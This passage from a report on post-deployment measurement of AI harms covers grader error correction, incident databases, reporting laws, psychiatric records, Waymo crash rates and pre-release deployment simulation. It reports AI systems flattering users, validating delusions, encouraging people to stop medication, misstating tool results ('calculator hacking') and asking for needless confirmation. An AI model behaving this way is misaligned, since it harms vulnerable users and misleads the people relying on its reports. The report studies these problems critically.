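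A developer that knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the grader would produce if no conversation contained the behaviour. The denominator adjusts for the true cases the grader misses. Here the formula gives $(0.01089 - 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001$, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

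The correction works only if the developer knows the specificity almost exactly. The next table keeps the flag rate at 1.09% and the sensitivity at 90%, but varies the specificity the developer assumes for the grader.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point either doubles the answer or makes it negative. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If the developer assumed 80% instead of 90%, the answer would be 0.11%.

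To estimate prevalence to within 0.05 percentage points by measuring specificity, people would have to check about 190,000 harmless conversations. Checking a random sample of flagged conversations takes far less work. If people read 1,000 of those and found 83 true cases, the estimated prevalence would be 0.10%, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points, provided the sensitivity is known. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a related approach to find mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. It applies the correction only to reports that a first search picked out, about 78% of which were true cases, because the corrected count "becomes meaningless" when only about 1 in 1,000 reports is a true case.

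This solution requires someone to read a thousand of the most sensitive conversations, which the grader was meant to avoid. It also gives no information about the cases the grader missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, the grader caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. A rate near zero from such a grader is not evidence that faults are rare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a grader is little better than chance, because the denominator of the formula is then close to zero.

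Errors also depend on the subject. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons as harmful, so harm would appear to rise if the game became more popular. The same classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Researchers therefore have to estimate error rates from the same mix of traffic as the count, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends using a random part of the same sample.

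Sharma and colleagues checked their grader on 50 conversations from the user-feedback data, chosen to include many severe cases. A person rated each conversation on seven scales. The grader gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are far too few to measure a very small rate of false alarms.

Their grader must still be much more specific than the one in the example. It rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe reality distortion, so even if all those ratings were wrong, its specificity would be above 99.9%. But one false alarm in every 2,000 conversations would explain about two-thirds of the severe ratings. The rate could also be too low, because in a separate check, the small model that did the first screening removed about 12% of the conversations that the full grader would have rated moderate or severe. The 0.076%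 is probably a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude, but Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

### From conversations to people

A hygienist's personal sampler measures one worker's exposure over a shift. Sharma and colleagues instead rated each of 1.5 million conversations separately, without linking those that belonged to the same person. About 1,140 conversations had severe reality distortion potential. They might have come from 1,140 people or from a few hundred people who each had several.

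OpenAI counts users, which is closer to personal sampling, but its figures cover a single week. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the share over a year would be 0.15% if they were always the same people and nearly 8% if they were different people each week. The first pattern would call for intensive help for a small group, and the second for safeguards that work for almost anyone.

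An average over conversations can also hide heavy users. Imagine a service with 1,000 users, of whom 990 have one conversation a day and 10 have fifty. Suppose 2% of the heavy users' conversations contain a harmful reply and nobody else's do. Then 10 of the service's 1,490 daily conversations, or 0.7%, contain a harmful reply. The ten heavy users receive about one harmful reply a day each and the other 990 users receive none, but the average makes the risk look small and evenly spread. Sorting conversations by subject, as Sharma and colleagues did, would not reveal this, just as placing workers in a similar exposure group does not reveal which of them stands closest to the machine.

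Exposure can rise even if the rate of harmful replies per conversation stays the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. Someone who has twice as many conversations at the same rate receives twice as many harmful replies.

Akpinar and colleagues found evidence of concentration on a smaller scale. In a collection of conversations involving delusions, the behaviours they looked for occurred together and continued from one reply to the next far more often than by chance. An average over all replies would understate what users in the worst conversations experienced.

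Developers can link a user's conversations when they want to. OpenAI explained in May 2026 that a request may look harmless until it is read with what the same person wrote in an earlier conversation. ChatGPT therefore keeps short notes about serious safety concerns for a limited time and uses them in later conversations. A company that linked conversations in a similar way could count how many people encountered a behaviour once, ten times or every day, which is the distribution that $N(d)$ represents. To do so, it would have to keep more information about its most vulnerable users.

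### Use that the records miss

Published counts mostly cover people who use a company's own consumer product. Tamkin and colleagues exclude business customers, including those who build products on Claude, from their published results, and Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer conversations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also leaves out business and education accounts and the programming tool Codex. Office work probably involves fewer conversations about relationships, so including it might lower the overall rate of harmful exchanges. A companion app built on a company's model might have a much higher rate, but the consumer figures would omit it too.

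Other conversations leave no records to sample. Some customers have agreements that the developer will keep no data, and temporary chats may be deleted before anyone analyses them. People can also download a model such as Llama and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see the conversations. Those who want to avoid safeguards have a reason to do this, so the records may miss some of the most dangerous use.

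Companies also delete ordinary conversations after a while, which protects privacy but makes it harder to study the past. To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. But the kind of people who left ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, so the trend does not show that Claude itself became more disempowering.

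### Who can see the records

In the United States, workers have a legal right to see records of their own exposure to toxic substances. Chatbot users can usually reread their own conversations, but they have no comparable way to learn whether a grader flagged those conversations or how their exposure compares with other people's. The developer owns the logs and decides what to measure and publish. Laws requiring companies to report serious incidents do not give outsiders access to the ordinary logs. Only the developer can replay its users' conversations through a new model before release.

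Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that this control makes technology companies unusually hard to study. They point out that an oil company has to gather data on the climate separately, whereas many digital products collect data on their effects in the course of normal business. Company scientists usually need permission to publish. The article describes a case in which four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support allegations that the company had hidden research on risks to children and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors.

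Companies can also influence results without hiding anything. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta researchers used a lenient test of statistical significance in a study of benefits to wellbeing, while studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election used a strict one. In one of the election studies, people who stopped using the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. This difference was not significant under the strict test but would have been under the lenient one.

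Usage records allow similar choices about which figure to report. OpenAI could describe the same traffic as 0.05% of messages, 0.15% of weekly users or more than a million people. All three are defensible, but the first sounds much less alarming than the last. Publishing several, as OpenAI did, makes it harder to mislead readers.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate their argument with examples, mostly from social media, which do not establish how often AI companies suppress findings. Anthropic published Sharma and colleagues' results even though they were unflattering. It also published the grader prompts, so other developers can repeat the measurement on their own traffic. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data even when doing so would be in the public interest. Outsiders still cannot check Anthropic's counts or find out what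 it measured but did not publish.

Much of what the public learns therefore depends on when a company chooses to publish. OpenAI did not publish its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT until 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) identify the lack of shared information as one of the main gaps in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The participants agreed that AI systems need to be monitored after release, but Rao and colleagues found that validated methods and even a common vocabulary were still at an early stage. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies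 and on monitoring incidents. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the British–Dutch test, which specifies how many samples hygienists should take and what result counts as a pass. Two companies that report the same prevalence may therefore have measured quite different things.

Opening the logs raises a serious privacy concern, because few people would want strangers to read what they told a chatbot during a breakdown. A system like Clio could instead let outside researchers submit a definition, have a grader apply it inside the company, and receive only the totals. An independent auditor could check a random sample of the flagged conversations under strict rules. Outsiders would then have much better exposure data, but they still wouldn't know what happened to users after they closed the chat. Evidence that someone went to hospital or lost a job would usually be in records that the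 AI company does not have.

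## Incident reports, medical records and employment data: linking AI use to outcomes

Hospitals, police forces, newspapers and statistics offices record what happens to people, but they seldom record how much AI those people used. So researchers who want to link AI use to outcomes usually have to estimate use from other sources.

### Why an incident count is not a rate

Two public databases collect news reports of harm involving AI. One is the AI Incident Database. The other is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD's monthly count has been rising. This doesn't establish that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the count depends on three things at once:

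$$\text{reports} = \text{use} \times \text{harm per unit of use} \times \text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose that over a year chatbot use doubles, harm per conversation falls by a quarter, and journalists become twice as likely to report any given case. The number of reports would triple ($2 \times 0.75 \times 2 = 3$), even though conversations had become safer.

To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need to know the total amount of AI use in which the harms occurred and roughly how many harms go unreported. News reports tend to cover sudden, dramatic events and miss slow or private ones, so they probably capture a much larger share of fatal crashes than of gradual losses of confidence.

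### A monitoring question about self-harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate changes in use from changes in harm. They begin with a "monitoring question" that specifies exactly what to count. Their main example has four parts:

| Part of the question | Self-harm example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and conversational AI systems |
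| Opportunity for harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The system encourages these, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | A calendar year (2024 compared with 2025) |

Mengesha and colleagues call their total "harm", but it counts bad replies, which are a form of exposure, and not injuries or deaths.

The researchers first searched incident databases. The OECD's database had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

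Mengesha and colleagues found no source that measured the number of bad replies directly, so they built an estimate from other figures:

1. They used ChatGPT's published user numbers and data on web traffic to estimate weekly US users of all chatbots. The estimate rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
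3. They multiplied by the share of replies that fell short, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Relevant conversations tripled while bad replies rose only 1.7-fold, so bad replies per conversation fell by about 45%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". They call a pattern "escalating" when use and harm per conversation both rise. They put the probability of "mitigating" at 59%, "escalating" at 10% and "unclassifiable" at 31%.

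The third step uses the weakest figures, which come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations. Real conversations are probably easier on average, so the figure of 4 million bad replies may be far too high. The estimated improvement per conversation is also just the improvement in those test scores, averaged over the year, so it would have been much the same whatever happened in real use. The most important part of the estimate therefore comes from a benchmark rather than from deployment.

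Yearly totals also hide changes within the year, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Under their assumptions, there would be about a fifth as many bad replies in December 2025 as in July, even though the total for 2025 is higher than the total for 2024.

They could not estimate how many people came to harm, and they had no separate figures for teenagers or for companion apps, where the risk may be quite different. They declined to give a trend for some other questions, including those on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Withholding a trend seems better than publishing one based mostly on guesses.

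### Reports from individuals

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained online that it had become excessively flattering. Some showed it validating conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, use this case to argue for permanent reporting schemes. Users had found a fault that OpenAI missed before release, but reports of it spread quickly on social media because it affected almost everyone and produced funny screenshots. A fault that affects a few people in an undramatic way might never attract attention.

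Under their proposal, anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would pool the reports, look for patterns and act on them. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, or an outside body. Existing incident databases, by contrast, mostly collect news events about AI in general and provide little information about how one system behaves.

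One proposed model for reporting harm from chatbots is the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Officials compare how often people report a problem with how often it would normally occur, and investigate if the reports are unusually frequent, as they did with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They know roughly how many doses people received and can estimate the normal rate from medical records. An outside administrator of a chatbot scheme would usually know neither how much people used the chatbots nor how often the problem normally occurs, so it could notice a new kind of harm but could not tell how common it was.

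A support group called the Human Line Project collects reports of mental harm linked to chatbots. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 of them, about half from the people affected and half from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. About 17% of all reports mentioned losing a job, and four described a death by suicide.

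These percentages describe people who chose to fill in a form about harm, so they do not show how common such harm is among chatbot users. Morrin and colleagues present the reports as an early warning, not as evidence of prevalence or cause. They could not check the diagnoses, and pairs of clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions.

Adjusting for the number of users also changes which app ranks higher in these reports. ChatGPT appeared in 126 of them and Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in 15. But Mengesha and colleagues give ChatGPT about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025 and Character.AI 45 million monthly users, which makes 0.15 reports per million users for ChatGPT and 0.33 for Character.AI. The raw count is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT is more dangerous. The rates are not good evidence that Character.AI is more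 dangerous either, because there are so few reports and we don't know how likely each app's users were to hear about the form.

Self-reports also miss people who don't realise that they have come to harm. Relatives and others mentioned loss of insight, the inability to recognise that something is wrong, more often than people describing themselves did, by 38 percentage points.

### What the law requires developers to report

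Mandatory reports could be more complete than voluntary ones, but current laws cover only some systems and harms. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI, such as some systems used in hiring or medicine, and the most capable general-purpose models. The duty has applied to these models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 or later.

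Reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish them. They also criticise the definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that most people would consider serious. The Act separately requires companies to monitor their products after release, but does not specify how they should analyse the data.

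California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply only to a small number of leading developers. Their reporting rules cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires publication of the reports.

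These rules may help officials respond quickly to an emergency, which is probably their main purpose. They will be much less useful for measuring how often ordinary users are harmed. A user's dependence on a chatbot will rarely trigger a report under either state law, and a regulator who receives ten reports can't calculate a rate without knowing how many people used the system.

### Driverless cars: crashes per mile

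Driverless cars are the clearest case where researchers have both a count of harms and a good denominator. A crash happens at a definite time and place, the damage is usually visible at once, and every car records its mileage. American operators must also report crashes to the federal road safety regulator.

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 34% of those miles were in Phoenix, 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 25% in Los Angeles. Human crash rates differ between cities, so a fair comparison has to weight each city's human crash rate by Waymo's share of miles there.

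In an early comparison covering 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo had about three injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 20. The ratio, 0.15, is calculated in the same way as the standardised mortality ratio for factory workers. Three crashes is a small number, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

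Later evidence is consistent with this. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles. It found that the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than the human rate at junctions, 92% lower for crashes involving pedestrians and 82% lower for those involving cyclists. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that a comparison published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. This result is an especially useful check on Waymo's own analyses because it comes from outside the company.

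The human baseline is harder to measure than Waymo's record. The baseline in the 2025 study came from state mileage figures and crashes reported to the police. People don't report every minor collision, but Waymo has to report many of them, so without an adjustment human drivers would look safer than they are. Researchers can add an estimate of the unreported crashes, but if the estimate is too high, Waymo will look better than it should.

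Police also vary in which crashes they record. The IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. The smaller difference in San Francisco may come from inconsistent recording rules, as Streetsblog USA notes, or Waymo may be relatively worse at driving there. The comparison is more reliable for crashes with serious injuries, which people are more likely to report, but these are rarer.

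Another objection, made in a Streetsblog USA headline, is that human drivers set a low standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The right baseline depends on the decision. The average driver is a reasonable comparison for a city that expects driverless taxis to replace ordinary traffic, but a poor one for a passenger who would otherwise take a train or ride with a careful professional driver.

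Even with these objections, the Waymo figures show better than any test track could how often the cars crash among real pedestrians and other drivers. That is possible because crashes are immediate and someone measured the miles. Most harm from chatbots takes time to appear, and nobody has measured the use that led to it.

### Psychiatric records that mention chatbots

Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University and two colleagues searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings generated with ChatGPT.

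Of more than 10 million clinical notes, 181 contained one of these words, and these came from 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and agreed that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

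These figures can't be turned into a reliable rate, because the right denominator is the number of patients who used chatbots, which nobody recorded. Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, which is too low if doctors often failed to ask about chatbots or write down the answer. Dividing 38 by 126 gives 30%, which is probably too high, because a doctor is more likely to mention a chatbot when it seems to have caused trouble.

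*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, reports that many patients use them but few tell their doctors. A study that counted patients as non-users whenever their medical records didn't mention AI use would therefore misclassify many users, which usually makes any real effect look smaller than it is.

The Danish researchers also could not know what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot. Someone may already be developing a delusion when they start talking to a chatbot about it. The researchers accepted that their results were not evidence of cause, but others described the work less cautiously. Aarhus University's *New research* opens by warning that people with mental illness who use chatbots risk getting worse, and presents this as a finding of the study.

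The OECD's monitor then listed the study itself as an incident. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) justifies the listing by stating that chatbot use had "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish study counted suicidal thoughts and self-harm as possible consequences but did not claim that chatbots caused any deaths. Anyone who adds up the monitor's entries will count the study alongside reports of individual injuries.

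Keyword searches can also count patients whose notes mention AI but don't document any use of it. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes a search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in the United States, for terms such as "AI" and "ChatGPT". The researchers found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes were relevant. They judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to the illness, and that 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it.

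Among the 28 patients with apparent AI psychosis, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than in the other two groups. The researchers suggest that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. This is plausible, but doctors may also ask more about recent habits when a patient has no history of psychosis. Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits both the suspicion that its flattery was harmful and the rapid growth in the number of chatbot users.

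Doctors could improve this evidence fairly easily by asking every new psychiatric patient the same questions about chatbot use, including those who seem to have no problem with it. Researchers could then follow users and non-users with similar symptoms and compare how often each group got worse. The groups would still differ in other ways, but researchers would at least know how many patients use chatbots, the denominator this evidence now lacks.

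### Does AI friendship cause loneliness?

Surveys can record both how people use AI and how they feel. In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, carried out with Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab. Gault (2026) writes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

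Users of AI companions could be more likely to be lonely than non-users even if the companions had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, as do 30% of the others. If the companion changes nobody's loneliness, 100 of the 340 users are lonely (29%), compared with 100 of the 660 non-users (15%). Users are nearly twice as likely to be lonely, entirely because lonely people were more likely to become users.

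Gallup's survey contains a hint that young people do this. Six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and they may well turn to chatbots for the same reason. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also cause both the loneliness and the AI use. The researchers say their findings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Following people over time helps show whether AI use or the outcome came first. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app maker's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later. This suggests that chatbot use and loneliness may each increase the other, but it does not rule out a common cause.

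In short experiments described by Moen, a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer chatbot had no discernible effect on loneliness. These results don't contradict the survey, because a chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening and still increase it over a year if it replaced the effort of making friends. But about 93% of the young people in Gallup's survey had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has evidently not replaced friends altogether for most of them.

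### Jobs: what AI could do and what people use it for

Employment data allow a more direct comparison between tested capability and observed use. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report published by Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured both for the same occupations.

Their measure of capability came from researchers who had rated whether a language model could make each task in a job at least twice as fast. A task scored 1 if a model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model needed additional software, and 0 otherwise. These ratings resemble hazard identification because a high score shows only that AI could change a job.

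Massenkoff and McCrory measured what they call "observed exposure" by checking which of the feasible tasks people were doing with Claude at work. They gave full weight to tasks that Claude carried out automatically and half weight to those in which it assisted a person. They then averaged the results across the tasks in each occupation, according to how much time workers spend on each task.

In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed use covered only 33%. Authorising repeat prescriptions was rated fully feasible, yet Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude doing it. Legal restrictions, software requirements and the need for human checks can keep people from using AI for a task it could do. The capability ratings were still informative, since 97% of the tasks observed in Claude's usage had been rated feasible.

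Massenkoff and McCrory then compared both measures with official US forecasts of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. Theoretical capability alone had no such relationship with the projections.

This is some evidence that observed use is the better predictor, but a projection is only an opinion. The government's forecasters may have lowered their expectations for programmers because they had read about people using AI to write code. Observed use and the projections would then agree even if AI had no effect on jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory also say that past official forecasts were little better than extending existing trends, which makes them a weak standard for judging other measures.

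Data on actual employment gave less support. Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. They found no systematic increase in the gap after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Their method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, so it would have revealed something like a severe recession for office workers but not a small effect.

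Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Older workers showed no such fall. Some of the young people who did not start these jobs may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or returned to education, none of which would add to unemployment.

It is also unclear how much of the fall AI caused. Before ChatGPT appeared, workers in the most exposed group earned 47% more than those in the unexposed group and were much more likely to have a postgraduate degree. A downturn in the technology industry would affect programmers but hardly affect cooks, even if AI had no effect. Comparing changes over time accounts for fixed differences between the groups, but not for a shock that affects one group more than the other.

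The usage data come from a single company, and Claude is especially popular with programmers. If customer service workers mostly use another company's model, their exposure will look too low. Combining records from several AI companies would solve this problem. The measure also assigns the same exposure to everyone in an occupation, as a job-exposure matrix does for factory workers, so it cannot distinguish a programmer who uses AI all day from one who never uses it. Distinguishing them would require linking individual workers' AI use to their employment records.

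The gap between 94% and 33% has probably changed too. The capability ratings date from early 2023, and models can now do far more. More people also use AI at work, so both figures are likely too low.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (July 2026), Edlich and Slok used Anthropic's data to study wages and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They compared observed AI use with what happened to workers rather than with projections. But ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so only three of the eleven years can show much effect from chatbots, while the official projections that Massenkoff and McCrory used run until 2034.

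## Forecasts checked against deployment: how well pre-release tests predict

A developer that forecasts how often a new chatbot will misbehave can check the forecast within weeks of release by counting the same behaviour in real conversations, whereas an employment forecast for 2034 takes years to check.

Benchmark scores do not reliably predict how models behave in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

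*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the ordinary messages. The prompts may still be close to what real attackers send, but according to the paper, we can't infer anything about deployment from a perfect score without an assumption linking the two, such as how often users send requests like those in the test.

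### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tests unreleased models on real conversations instead. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after one of the user's messages.
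2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. An AI grader labels each reply for every behaviour on the list. If it flags 20 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The team then freezes the forecast and the grader's instructions.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

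Williams and colleagues applied this to the launches of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or the encouragement of emotional dependence, and nine were kinds of misconduct, such as inventing the result of a web search.

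The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates, so they could not adjust the forecasts to fit those rates. The main results come from the April forecasts, but someone deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first ones.

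### The direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already uses in launch decisions. These are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. If the new model fails on more of them than the old one did, the forecast is that the behaviour will become more common. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content at each of three launches:

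| Actual change in the rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Williams and colleagues emphasise the first row, 92% against 54%, which is reasonable because large changes matter most to a developer. However, nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so a developer with a new set of forecasts should expect closer to 20 right out of 27.

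Three of the difficult prompts' six failures in the first row concern extremism. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the saturated benchmark predicted no change each time, while the rate in real use varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times, a much smaller gap.

### The size of the rate

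The correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs. The summary in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

These figures overstate how well the tests predict, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. Anyone who knew last year's rates could predict that invented facts would be more common than praise for extremists. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of about 0.87, and the median error is again about 1.5-fold.

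Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with this no-change guess, using a score that penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

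| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
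| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row is excellent, as it predicted a threefold increase that the no-change guess would have missed. The worst forecast is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched. The simulation implied that this behavior would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

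The rows on emotional reliance and delusions are more worrying for research on psychological harm. The simulation forecast rates slightly below the old model's for both behaviours, but both became more common. A developer who trusted the simulation would have released GPT-5.4 expecting neither to get worse.

The average score depends heavily on a few common behaviours. The simulation would have beaten the no-change guess without the fabricated-facts category, but it would have lost by far more without its success in the first row. Twenty behaviours and one launch are too few to settle which method predicts better.

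The simulation predicted rates better than the difficult prompts did for six of nine kinds of disallowed content, and its average score was also better ($p = 0.047$). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. In the comparison using the forecasts registered before release, the simulation did better in seven of nine categories, but its advantage in average score could easily have been due to chance ($p = 0.13$).

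The comparison also put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage, because the team had little data for converting failure rates on them into rates in ordinary use. For each category, it fitted a line to results from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt on non-violent crime, so the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the measured rate was 11.4. Some of that error comes from the conversion rather than the prompts.

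### Where the errors came from

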